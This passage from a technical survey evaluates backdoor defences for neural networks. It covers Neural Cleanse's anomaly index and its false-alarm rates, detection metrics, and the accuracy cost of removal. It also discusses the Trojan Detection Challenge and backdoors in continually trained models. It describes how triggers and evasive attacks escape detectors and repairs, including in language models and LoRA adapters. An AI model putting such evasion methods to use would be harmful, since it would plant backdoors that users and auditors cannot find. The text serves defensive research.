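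*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proves that a backdoor whose trigger is a single pixel gets the same score as no backdoor, so an index below 2 provides no information about a two-class model.

This affects many continual-learning experiments, including those on the two-class tasks of SplitMNIST and SplitCIFAR10. If the model has a separate output for each task and the defender scans each output separately, every scan gives a score of 0.67. A model with one growing output layer also has only two classes after its first task, and the first task is often the poisoned one.

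With three classes, Neural Cleanse can flag a model, but the flag is unreliable. If the norms are 50, 60 and 62, the MAD is 2 and the smallest norm has an index of 3.37, although 50 is not much smaller than 60. If the three norms were drawn uniformly at random from some range, a clean model would be flagged about one time in four.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) introduces a test that checks each class separately. To check "cat" as a target, the defender finds the smallest change that makes the model label one dog photograph "cat", then tries that change on the other dog photographs. The expected transferability (ET) is the share of those other photographs on which the change works, averaged over all the starting photographs.

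For any pair of dogs, the changes may transfer in both directions, in neither, or in only one. By symmetry, the one-way cases divide equally, so

$$\text{ET}=p_{\text{both}}+\frac{1-p_{\text{both}}-p_{\text{neither}}}{2}=\frac12+\frac{p_{\text{both}}-p_{\text{neither}}}{2}.$$

A backdoor trigger works on most photographs of dogs, which brings ET close to 1. In a clean model, the smallest change that changes the model's answer for one photograph usually fails on another, so ET stays below one half. Xiang and colleagues therefore use one half as the threshold for every data set, and they report excellent detection on six image data sets. They support the claim about clean models with experiments and a proof for a simplified linear classifier, so the claim is not guaranteed to hold for every network.

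### How often a threshold of 2 flags a clean model

The 95% associated with an index threshold of 2 describes a single clean class. If the norms are normally distributed, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the centre, and about 2.3% lie further below it. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are and how often the method detects them. Researchers often misinterpret the threshold. For example, *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) states that an index above 2 means the model has a backdoor "with 95% confidence".

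Neural Cleanse tests every class, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of classes. A rough calculation, which is not in the original paper, treats the norms as independent and their median and spread as known. The chance that a clean model with $K$ classes has at least one flagged class is then

$$1-(1-0.0228)^K .$$

This gives 21% for 10 classes, 63% for 43 classes and 90% for 100 classes. With only 10 classes, the true rate is probably higher because 10 norms give a poor estimate of the spread.

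Real norms do not always follow a normal distribution. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), a threshold of 2 flagged 6 of 10 clean MobileNet models trained on traffic signs in 43 classes, which is close to the calculated 63%. But it flagged none of the five clean models that Wang and colleagues tested, although two had more than 1,000 classes. Their norms must have included fewer very small values than a normal distribution would produce. In the backdoored model with 1,283 classes, a normal distribution would produce about 29 false flags, and the scan produced 23. A threshold of 2 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed false alarm rate.

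The index can still help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones when the threshold is wrong. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* also reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with 0.5 being no better than chance. For ordinary backdoors, the AUC was 0.84 on the MobileNet models that had so many false alarms, and between 0.8 and 1 across all six combinations of network and data set. A defender with enough clean baselines could have chosen a better threshold for those models.

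### Triggers that the search does not suit

The search assumes that one small pattern works on nearly every image. Input-aware triggers break this assumption, as Kang and colleagues argued, though they did not run a scan. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), triggers worked 99.32% of the time on the CIFAR-10 images they were made for, but the model still classified 88.16% of images correctly when they carried another image's trigger. The backdoored models had low anomaly indices.

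Large triggers can escape detection because the target class no longer has an unusually small mask norm. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs, detection failed beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the face model with 1,283 classes. The limit also depends on the clean classes, because a fairly large trigger can still be detected when they need large masks.

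A trigger can have a large L1 norm and still be hard to see. A mask with a value of 0.05 at all 1,024 pixels of a small image has a norm of 51, about three times that of a solid 4 × 4 square, so the L1 penalty favours small patches over faint patterns that cover the whole image. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a faint pattern of this kind, and its backdoored models scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

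The outlier test also assumes that most classes are not targets. Wang and colleagues planted several backdoors in a traffic-sign classifier, each with its own trigger and target class, and detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. For digit classification, the limit was 3 of 10 classes. The search still reconstructed the right trigger for every target class, and all of these triggers had smaller norms than those of the clean classes. The failure came from reducing the norms to an index, and someone who looked at the full list might have noticed two separate groups.

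Several triggers for the same class are easier to handle. In a test with nine square triggers at different positions on traffic signs, one scan found only one trigger, but three rounds of scanning and repair reduced the ASR of all nine to below 5%. Finding a backdoor that works only on images from one class requires a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. Wang and colleagues found such a backdoor this way on digits, but searching every pair multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

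The index can also depend on how well the backdoor works. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) compared clean models, ordinary backdoored models and backdoored models with a deliberately reduced ASR. The target class was a clear outlier in the ordinary backdoored models but not in the weakened ones, although these still responded to the trigger. This result is expected from the method's objective, because the search needs a pattern that works on over 99% of images. If the attacker's trigger works on only 45%, the search has to add to it or find a different pattern.

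This matters for continual learning, where ASR often declines gradually. If the index of a backdoored model falls from 3.5 to 1.5 after several updates, the backdoor may have disappeared or may just be too weak for this search to find. Measuring ASR with the real trigger at the same checkpoint would show which happened.

### Natural shortcuts and the calibrated version

Neural Cleanse can also find shortcuts in clean models, because its search for a trigger minimises the same loss as a search for a universal perturbation, which needs no backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 model, Lukas and Kerschbaum found that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed a pattern resembling an aeroplane. The model reasonably classified it as "airplane", but no attacker had planted it.

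Natural patterns can cause both false alarms and missed backdoors. Neural Cleanse wrongly flags a clean class that has an unusually small pattern, and the real trigger may not stand out if many clean classes have small patterns. The search can also stop at a natural pattern for the target class and never reach the smaller trigger.

*CLIP-Inspector* describes this problem in CLIP, a large model that matches images to text. Neural Cleanse built patterns that worked more than 99% of the time for both clean and backdoored classes, and the paper concludes that the method cannot distinguish them. A pattern's success was not useful evidence here, because the search is designed to achieve it for every class. But the mask norm may have contained some information. It was 9,875 for the class examined in a clean model and between 575 and 4,896 for the target classes of four backdoored models.

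Lukas and Kerschbaum's calibrated version tries to cancel out the natural patterns. The defender first repairs a copy of the suspect model with trusted images. For each class, the defender then searches for a pattern that makes the suspect model choose that class while the repaired copy still answers correctly. A natural pattern should affect both models, since they are nearly identical, whereas a trigger should affect only the suspect model. The model's score is the highest score over all classes.

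The published formula for the score seems inconsistent with this purpose. It subtracts the repaired copy's accuracy from the pattern's success rate on the suspect model, with both measured on the same images. A trigger that succeeds 99% of the time and leaves the repaired copy 95% accurate would score 4 points, while a natural pattern with the same success rate that leaves the copy 5% accurate would score 94. Subtracting the rate at which the repaired copy predicts the target class would instead rank triggers above natural patterns, as intended. The reported results are better than chance, so the experiments probably used something like this.

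For patch triggers, the calibrated version had a higher AUC than Neural Cleanse at every number of poisoned images tested. The table gives its results for six attacks on ResNet-18, with ASR followed by AUC:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 0.76 | 97% / 0.97 |
| Adaptive blend | 94% / 0.65 | 56% / 0.95 |
| Adaptive patch | 100% / 0.73 | 75% / 1.00 |
| Adversarial clean-label | 98% / 0.68 | 46% / 0.55 |
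| Reflections | 38% / 0.70 | 74% / 1.00 |
| WaNet | 29% / 0.65 | 20% / 0.63 |

Attacks with higher success rates were not consistently easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, the reflection attack was about as detectable as the adversarial clean-label attack, although its ASR was 60 points lower. Within a single attack, however, success and detectability rose together at first. As the number of poisoned images in BadNets increased from 5 to 20, its ASR rose from 69% to 99% and its AUC from 0.56 to 0.80. Adding more poisoned images after that did not make the attack much easier to detect.

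The high ImageNet scores also show that a search for one constant pattern can detect some triggers that are not constant, such as reflections. But Lukas and Kerschbaum trained only three backdoored models per setting on ImageNet and repeated the experiment three times, so these AUCs are imprecise. On CIFAR-10, where they trained 20, an AUC of 0.65 to 0.76 still means many errors.

Calibration can work only if the repair removes the backdoor. When Lukas and Kerschbaum tested an attacker who controls the whole training process, the ASR after repair was still at least 75%, and the AUC was at most 0.66. They partly attribute the low AUC to a trigger that is hard for their detector to reconstruct, but a repaired copy that still contains the backdoor is also a poor reference for calibration.

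### Deeper networks and different settings

Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on attacks it should be able to detect. They used small, fixed patches covering 3.5% of the image and trained a clean and a backdoored version of four large networks on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. ASR was above 99% in every backdoored model. The results were:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
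| VGG19 | Correct for both versions | Flagged both versions |
| ResNet101 | Flagged neither | Flagged both versions |
| Inceptionv4 | Flagged neither | Flagged neither |
| ResNeXt152 | Flagged neither | Flagged neither |

Neural Cleanse flagged three of the eight backdoored models and two of the eight clean ones. In the deeper networks, the reconstructed patterns looked more like objects of the target class than like the patch. The experiment had only one pair of models per combination, so it can't give precise error rates, but it shows that Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor even when its ASR is high and its trigger is simple. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless considered Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

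Results also vary because researchers run different versions of the test. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* ran the search three times from different starting points and kept the smallest mask, to avoid poor solutions. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) used up to 300 steps per class, a fixed weight on mask size, and an extra term that favours smooth masks. It also replaced the L1 norm with the average mask value in the final score, but this leaves the index the same because it divides every norm by the same number of pixels. The other changes can alter which masks the search finds.

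The number of classes searched can change the result. For the face model with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues tried a faster scan that completed the search for only 200 classes. The index hardly changed (3.92 and 3.91), but false flags fell from 23 to 9. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* also found Neural Cleanse unstable, with both false alarms and misses, when the size, shape or pattern of the trigger varied.

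A test on a vision transformer shows how much the settings can matter. In *DF-LoGiT*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) edited an ImageNet model to answer "goldfish" when an image contained at least two of three small patches. The attack worked on 98% of images with two patches and all images with three. They ran Neural Cleanse on 100 of the 1,000 classes, always including goldfish.

With the original objective, the search produced masks covering more than half of the image. These patterns worked almost perfectly for every class tested, and the five highest-ranked classes did not include goldfish. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the requirement for two patches, which leaves the search with many equally good, dense solutions. But the top five masks all covered between 52.6% and 52.9% of the image, which suggests that the size penalty had little influence at the chosen weight. This version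 kept that weight fixed, unlike the original method. Running the same search on the unedited model would help separate the two explanations.

Shen and colleagues then limited every mask to 2% of the image, slightly more than the 1.5% that the three patches cover. The highest index was 3.052, well above the threshold, but it belonged to "pencil sharpener". The reconstructed pattern for that class worked on only 0.03% of images, and the pattern for goldfish worked on none.

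The pencil-sharpener mask covered 1.84% of the image and the next smallest covered 1.86%. The limit forced all the masks to nearly the same size, which made the MAD tiny, so a trivial difference produced a high index. The original method accepts a mask only if its pattern works on nearly all the clean images, which would have ruled out this result.

When Neural Cleanse flags a backdoored model but identifies the wrong target class, a study that counts flagged models records a detection, while one that requires the correct class records a failure. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* reports results under both criteria, and they can differ greatly. For one attack on ResNet-18 models trained on traffic signs, the AUC was 1 using the highest anomaly index of any class and 0.2 using only the index of the true target class. The scan separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly,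 but because of some difference other than a small trigger for the target class.

### What an index below 2 shows about an attack

An index below 2 means that one version of the search, run on one model, found no class whose reconstructed mask was unusually small compared with the others. Papers often draw broader conclusions from such a score. *BadBone* (2026) tested six backdoored CIFAR-10 models, and all scored below 2, one of them at 1.03. It concludes that Neural Cleanse "cannot mitigate our attacks", although it tested only detection and did not try to repair the models.

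*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) calls its attack "impervious to neural cleansing" on similar grounds. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored and clean models both had an index below 2, but the backdoored model's was higher. If that difference held across many models, a defender with clean baselines could detect the attack by lowering the threshold.

A single pair of models can't establish a difference between clean and backdoored scores. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a clean CIFAR-10 model scored 1.32, while two backdoored models scored 0.81 and 1.65. Differences like these may reflect ordinary variation between training runs, which only repeated clean and backdoored runs can measure. The 0.81 score therefore doesn't establish that its model is the stealthiest, or even less suspicious than the clean one.

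A low score also applies only to the model as it was when the defender scanned it. The backdoors in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* stay inactive until the owner compresses the model to save memory or computation. The detectors often missed them in the full-size model but found them reliably after compression. Likewise, a scan done before an update may not reliably show whether the updated model has a backdoor.

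A low Neural Cleanse score also does not rule out detection by other means. The same paper tested MNTD, a detector that learns to recognise backdoored models from thousands of examples, on CIFAR-10 models with a backdoor that pruning activates. For the standard version of the attack on three kinds of network, Neural Cleanse had an AUC between 0.38 and 0.56, which is no better than guessing, while MNTD had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.88.

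## Error rates of detection and attack success after removal

Papers use the phrase "evades the defence" for three different results. A detector may fail to flag a backdoored model, as Neural Cleanse does when its anomaly index stays low. A detector that examines inputs or training examples may fail to flag the ones that contain a trigger. Or a removal defence may alter the model but leave its ASR high. Each result calls for different numbers:

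| Failure | What the tester compares | Numbers to report |
|---|---|---|
| A detector misses the model | Backdoored and clean models | Share of each that the detector flags |
| A detector misses triggered inputs or poisoned examples | Altered and unaltered inputs or examples | Share of each that the detector flags |
| A removal defence leaves the backdoor in place | One model before and after repair | ASR and clean accuracy, both times |

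Testing a detector on inputs to one model doesn't measure its error rate across models. A screen that flags 95 of 100 triggered photographs sent to one backdoored classifier might still miss every trigger sent to another. ASR alone doesn't measure a detector's performance either, because a detector leaves the model unchanged. But ASR is the most commonly reported number in the literature. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report it, while 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy.

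### Error rates and the choice of threshold

Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 backdoored models and 5 of 100 clean ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 90% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 5%. Let $TP$ and $FP$ be the numbers of correct and false flags, $FN$ the number of backdoored models missed and $TN$ the number of clean models passed. Then

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

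The F1 score combines the true positive rate (also called recall) with precision, the share of flags that are correct. In the example, precision is 95% and F1 is 92%.

F1 depends on the proportion of backdoored models in the test. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) used a pool of 216 backdoored and 72 clean models. A useless detector that flagged every model in that pool would have an F1 of 86%.

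Most detectors produce a score, and the tester chooses the threshold for an alarm. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC, called AUC in the previous section) is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. AUROC does not depend on the threshold or the ratio of backdoored to clean models, but it may not show how well a detector performs when false alarms must be rare.

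For example, suppose one detector scores half of the backdoored models higher than any clean model, and scores the other half as if they were clean. Its AUROC is 75%, and it catches 52.5% of backdoored models at a 5% FPR. Suppose a second detector's scores for clean and backdoored models are normally distributed with the same spread, but the average is higher for backdoored models. This detector can also have an AUROC of 75%, but it would then catch only about 24% of backdoored models at the same FPR.

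Reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR shows this difference. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC and TPR at a 5% FPR, using 100 triggered and 100 clean inputs per setting. A 5% FPR on 100 clean inputs is five false alarms, so a test of this size is too small to estimate an FPR of 0.1% well. The exact threshold matters less when a detector separates triggered from clean inputs almost completely. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), raising the threshold reduced false alarms while TPR stayed near 100%.

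An AUROC that pools several attacks can also hide poor detection of one of them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US government research programme that ran detection contests from 2020. While preparing a round on Android malware classifiers, the organisers found a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one attack.

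Each detector gave a probability that a model was backdoored, and TrojAI initially ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a probability of 99% produces a loss of 4.6, while answering 50% produces a loss of 0.69 for any model. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it would not change if a detector became overconfident about every model but kept them in the same order.

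### When most flagged models are clean

Research tests often contain equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, but a company checking downloaded models may encounter few backdoors. Suppose 1% of 10,000 models have one, and the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 90 of 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. In general, if a share $p$ of models is backdoored,

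$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{p\,\text{TPR}+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}} .$$

The same detector's F1 score falls from 92% in the balanced test to 26% here, although its error rates have not changed. The company would need to reduce FPR to about 0.9% for half of the detector's flags to be correct. Raising TPR to 100% instead would make only 17% of them correct.

Screening inputs is even harder when triggers are rare. If 1 in 10,000 inputs contains a trigger, fewer than 1 in 500 alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

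The company could run a second detector on the flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 77% of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. But the errors may not be independent. Reese and colleagues report that natural shortcuts are common in clean models, and two detectors that find the same shortcut will both raise a false alarm.

### How many models a rate requires

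A single score from a single backdoored model cannot give a detection rate. A detector that catches 95% of such models still has a 5% chance of missing the one in the test. The score also provides no information about false alarms, which only clean models can reveal. The table shows how high the FPR could still be, with 95% confidence, after a test with no false alarms:

| Clean models tested | Highest plausible FPR |
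|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

These figures assume that the clean models are independent and resemble those the detector will scan in use. Scanning the same model several times measures the detector's randomness but adds no new models. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) trained 10 clean and 10 backdoored models per data set and scanned each five times. The resulting 50 scans of clean models per data set therefore give less evidence about FPR than scans of 50 separate models would.

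A threshold is also unreliable when it is set from too few clean models. For one language model, Qwen, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* set its threshold at the score of a single clean model. Every working backdoor scored at least 1.34 times the threshold, but another clean model from the same source would have an even chance of exceeding the threshold.

Testing more clean models can reveal a high false alarm rate. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained almost clean "twins" of backdoored CIFAR-10 models. Each twin had the same recipe and random seed as its backdoored counterpart, but at most ten altered images in its training data and an ASR below 5%. Summed over seven attacks, their results show that Neural Cleanse flagged 16 of 50 twins, or 32%. At that false alarm rate, if 1% of models were backdoored and Neural Cleanse caught 90% of them, fewer than 3% of its flags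 would be correct.

Reducing repeated tests to a yes or no also discards the detection rate. Eggen and colleagues trained each of their sixteen backdoors with ten seeds and counted Neural Cleanse as successful if it identified the target class for at least half of the seeds. It failed on all sixteen backdoors, but a detection rate of 40% would also have counted as a failure.

Tests of a detector's true positive rate should use models whose backdoors work. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* ran its detector on six add-ons to a language model. One trained with five poisoned examples had not learned the backdoor, and its maximum score was 0.02, the same as a clean add-on's. Counting it as a miss would have understated the true positive rate. Add-ons trained with 15 and 20 poisoned examples scored 0.28 and 0.53, and those trained with 25 and 50 both scored 1. However, the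 detector's test phrases included the real trigger, which made detection easier than it would be for a defender who had to guess it.

The object-detection study removed failed attacks from its pool before measuring detection, keeping only models that worked well on clean images and almost completely failed on triggered ones. This prevents failed attacks from counting as stealthy ones, but it also excludes weak backdoors, such as those that later training has partly erased. TPR measured on strong backdoors may therefore overstate how often detectors catch weak ones. Detection can also fall at lower poison rates. The class-subspace study found that the detector UNICORN caught 54% of BadNets models at a poison rate of 0.1%, compared with a published 95% at 5%. For another detector, BTI-DBF, the figures were 72% and 100%.

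### What removal does to accuracy

Evaluating a removal defence requires measuring at least ASR and clean accuracy, both before and after removal. A low final ASR is not enough, because a defence can achieve it by making the model useless. In Abad and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, most defences either left ASR high or reduced clean accuracy almost to zero.

The loss of accuracy on a backdoored model is not simply the price of removing the backdoor, since the same procedure may also damage a clean model. Xu and colleagues measured this by applying each defence to the twins. The table gives average accuracy losses for BadNets on CIFAR-10, over eleven seeds:

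| Defence | Loss on the backdoored model, in points | Loss on the twin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| NAD | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| SAU | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| I-BAU | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 |

NAD trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. SAU and I-BAU search for input changes that mislead the model and train it to resist them. ABL tries to isolate poisoned examples and make the model unlearn them. All five defences reduced ASR to 5% or less with every seed, but their effects on accuracy differed greatly.

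An owner who repairs every model without testing it first will mostly repair clean ones. If a share $p$ of models has this backdoor, the expected loss is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}}+p\,c_{\text{backdoored}},$$

where each $c$ is the loss on that kind of model. With $p$ at 1%, I-BAU costs 5.7 points on average and fine-tuning 0.1. Benchmarks normally report only the loss on backdoored models, as if $p$ were 100%.

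Repairing only the models that a detector flags can reduce this loss, even when the detector is poor. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) presents a detector that flagged 25% of clean models. Repairing those models led to an average loss of 2.7 points, or about 0.7 points when spread over all the clean models. In the same study, repairing every clean model with NAD or I-BAU led to an average loss of between 20 and 31 points.

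The NAD result is very different from the 0.3 points that Xu and colleagues measured. The two studies used different set-ups, and the amount of clean data available for the repair can matter a lot. Xu and colleagues found that a clean model lost 3.8 points after fine-pruning when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but only 0.3 points when the defender had all of it.

Accuracy before repair also affects the comparison. BackdoorBench, a widely used public benchmark, trained its models for three attacks, including WaNet, without ever lowering the learning rate. This left the models undertrained, so fine-tuning improved them even when they had no backdoor. On the WaNet twins, three defences that involve fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average because they finished the training. When Xu and colleagues corrected the learning-rate schedule, the same defences lowered accuracy by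 0.8 points.

BackdoorBench combines the changes into a defence effectiveness rating,

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big[\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\text{CA})+1\big],$$

where each $\Delta$ is the fall caused by the defence, written as a fraction. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Because any gain in accuracy counts as zero, the rating hides the effect of undertraining. It also treats a point of ASR as equal to a point of accuracy, which an owner may not.

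Average accuracy can hide damage to one class after a repair, just as it can after an attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) repaired a 100-class model with an input-aware backdoor. ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy in each of three repairs. In continual learning, comparing each class's accuracy before and after repair would also show whether the repair had damaged an old task.

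### Comparing ASR at the same accuracy budget

Most removal defences have a setting that trades accuracy for a lower ASR. The invented example below prunes increasing numbers of neurons from one backdoored model:

| Neurons pruned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| 20% | 91% | 80% |
| 40% | 88% | 30% |
| 60% | 70% | 4% |

If the owner accepts an accuracy loss of at most 2 points, pruning has to stop at 20% and the backdoor survives. With a limit of 5 points, pruning can continue to 40% and ASR falls to 30%. With no limit, pruning appears to remove the backdoor almost completely, but the model loses 22 points of accuracy. Two defences are comparable only when both use the same limit, because an attack can be reported as surviving just because the tester stopped early.

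Eggen and colleagues stopped pruning, clipping and noise injection when accuracy had fallen by 5%. Clipping limits the size of the model's parameters, and noise injection adds random numbers to them. The table shows ASR for four of their sixteen backdoors, including how often the same trigger worked on the unrepaired clean model:

| Classifier and change of class | Clean model | Backdoored model | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
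|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 85% |
| ResNet18, erythroblast to basophil (blood cells) | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| ResNet18, lymphocytes to debris (tissue) | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% | 68% |
| Vision Transformer, lymphocyte to monocyte (blood cells) | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% | 71% |

They conclude that no defence neutralised the attack without making the model unusable. The ship-to-truck result supports this, but clipping left the tissue backdoor only 8 points above the clean model and the erythroblast backdoor only 5. Clipping may therefore have removed most of the effect of these two backdoors within the budget. Testing the trigger on a clean model after the same clipping would show how much of the effect remained.

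No single defence was best in every case. Pruning worked best on the Vision Transformer backdoor in the table but raised the tissue backdoor's ASR from 88% to 99%. Testing only pruning would therefore have made the tissue backdoor seem harder to remove than it was.

A low ASR after repair may also be temporary. Song and colleagues cite work in which backdoors quickly returned in repaired models, and Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

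### SentiNet and I-BAU against the latent task backdoor

Guo and colleagues tested whether their latent task backdoor could evade SentiNet and I-BAU. They used a ResNet18 trained on SplitCIFAR10 with the LwF learning method and a fixed trigger. They had adjusted the attack to both defences. The results were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy, before and after | Relative fall in accuracy | ASR, before and after | Relative fall in ASR |
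|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | 83% to 81% | 2.4% | 90% to 89.5% | 0.56% |
| I-BAU | 83% to 79% | 4.8% | 90% to 88% | 2.2% |

The paper reports the reductions as relative changes. In percentage points, SentiNet reduced ASR by 0.5 and accuracy by 2, while I-BAU reduced ASR by 2 and accuracy by 4. SentiNet's 0.5-point reduction in ASR is too small to interpret, since ASR varied by ±1 point in the same setting in the main experiment.

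SentiNet finds the region of an image that most influences the model's answer and pastes it onto other images. If the model then gives those images the same label as the original, the region may contain a trigger. Because SentiNet is a detector, the natural measures of its performance are the shares of triggered and clean images it flags, rather than ASR and accuracy. Guo and colleagues report neither share.

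The table allows a guess at both rates. If the test counted every flagged triggered image as a failed attack and every flagged clean image as an error, SentiNet flagged 0.56% of the triggered images on which the attack worked and 2.4% of the clean images that the model classified correctly. Flagging clean images more often than triggered ones would be a clear failure of detection. But if the test masked the suspicious region instead of rejecting the image, these figures would describe an attempt at repair rather than detection rates.

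I-BAU is a removal defence, so ASR and accuracy are the right measures. It removed little of the backdoor and lowered the model's accuracy by almost 5%. Its DER is 0.49, slightly worse than doing nothing. This is good evidence that I-BAU failed in this setting, but the reason is less clear. Xu and colleagues found that, on models trained only once, I-BAU reduced the ASR of BadNets to 5% or less with every seed. It could have failed here because of the adjustment, because the backdoor sits in stable neurons, or because I-BAU is difficult to apply to a continually trained model. Running it on BadNets and on the unadjusted latent attack in the same continual-learning system would help separate these explanations.

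The experiment covered only one of the paper's six learning methods and one of its three image data sets. Guo and colleagues did not test the attack against Neural Cleanse, which they describe as similar to I-BAU, or against Activation Clustering and MNTD, which they describe as similar to SentiNet. SentiNet examines inputs, while Activation Clustering examines training data and MNTD judges whole models, so SentiNet's failure is only weak evidence that the other two would fail.

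### A competition among attacks that had to work

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge measured detectability under rules that excluded failed attacks. In its evasive track, teams made backdoored models that were hard to detect. Each team received 200 clean models that classified handwritten digits and 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target label. The team then had to train 200 backdoored models that matched the specifications.

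According to the competition's rules page, *Tracks*, the server rejected any submission with an average ASR below 97%. Six of the 200 models could therefore have failed completely if the rest worked every time. The server then ran several detectors to distinguish the accepted models from held-out clean ones. The score was the highest AUROC that any detector achieved, and the lowest score won, so a team could not win if any detector easily identified its models.

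The organisers trained one of the detectors, MNTD, on part of each team's own submission and tested it on the rest, repeating this so that every model took a turn in the test set. This made MNTD a stronger opponent than a detector trained only on older attacks. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, give the final scores:

| Attack | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|
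| Standard backdoors | 94.1% |
| Organisers' evasive backdoors | 73.9% |
| Third place | 54.2% |
| Second place | 52.6% |
| First place | 49.3% |

Since all of these attacks met the same ASR requirement, the differences mostly reflect how well the detectors could recognise them.

The scoring rule was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing a detector's AUROC below 50%, even though a defender can turn an AUROC of 30% into 70% by reversing the detector's scores. Measuring the distance from 50% in either direction would have avoided this. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning attacks still beat the organisers' attacks after accounting for this flaw, and that MNTD did no better than chance.

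For the final round, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to make new backdoored models and mixed them with an equal number of clean ones. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 60.3%, and two other established detectors, MNTD and ABS, were at about 49%. The method had evaded the detectors in the first round, but two teams' new detectors reached 100% and a third reached 99.7%. One of the two that reached 100% worked directly on the models' parameters.

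A detector can also get a perfect score by exploiting accidental differences in how organisers make the models. After a participant found a loophole in the detection track, the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Addition to the competition rules* banned detectors from using leftover differences such as the names of Python classes or a counter of training batches. These can separate backdoored models from clean ones without detecting a backdoor. The organisers also made their own backdoored models by giving clean ones extra training, so a detector might recognise the extra training rather than the backdoor. Giving some clean models the same amount of extra training on unpoisoned data would test whether it does.

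## Inspecting a model that keeps changing

The owner of a continually trained model can inspect it after every task, but later inspections can be harder. Clean images from earlier tasks may no longer be available for a Neural Cleanse search. The number of classes also grows, which affects any score that compares classes. The anomaly index is uninformative for a two-class model, and by the rough calculation given earlier, the chance that it flags a clean model rises from 37% with 20 classes to 90% with 100. The backdoor also changes, and at a given check it may be too weak to find or may not work yet.

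### Detection rate, delay and harm

Suppose a researcher trains many backdoored models on the same task sequence and runs a detector on every checkpoint. The detection rate at a checkpoint is the share of these models that the detector flags there. If the poison enters at task $p$, the time to first detection is

$$T=\min\{t\ge p:\ \text{the detector flags checkpoint }t\}-p .$$

A model poisoned in the first task and first flagged after the third has a $T$ of 2. If the run ends without an alarm, the researcher knows only that $T$ is longer than the run, as with survivability.

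A third measure is the harm done before detection. Let $v_t$ be the number of triggered inputs that reach the model while checkpoint $t$ is in use, and $s_t$ its ASR. If the owner checks each checkpoint before using it and withdraws the model at the first alarm, the number of successful attacks is

$$H=\sum_{t=p}^{p+T-1} v_t\,s_t .$$

In the invented cat-and-dog example, ASR was 99%, 80% and 45% after the three tasks. With 100 triggered photographs per checkpoint, 224 attacks would succeed if no alarm ever came. An alarm at the first check prevents all of them, an alarm at the second comes after 99 have succeeded, and an alarm at the third comes after 179. A detector that always finds the backdoor at the third check therefore detects it in every run, but only after 80% of the 224 successful attacks have happened.

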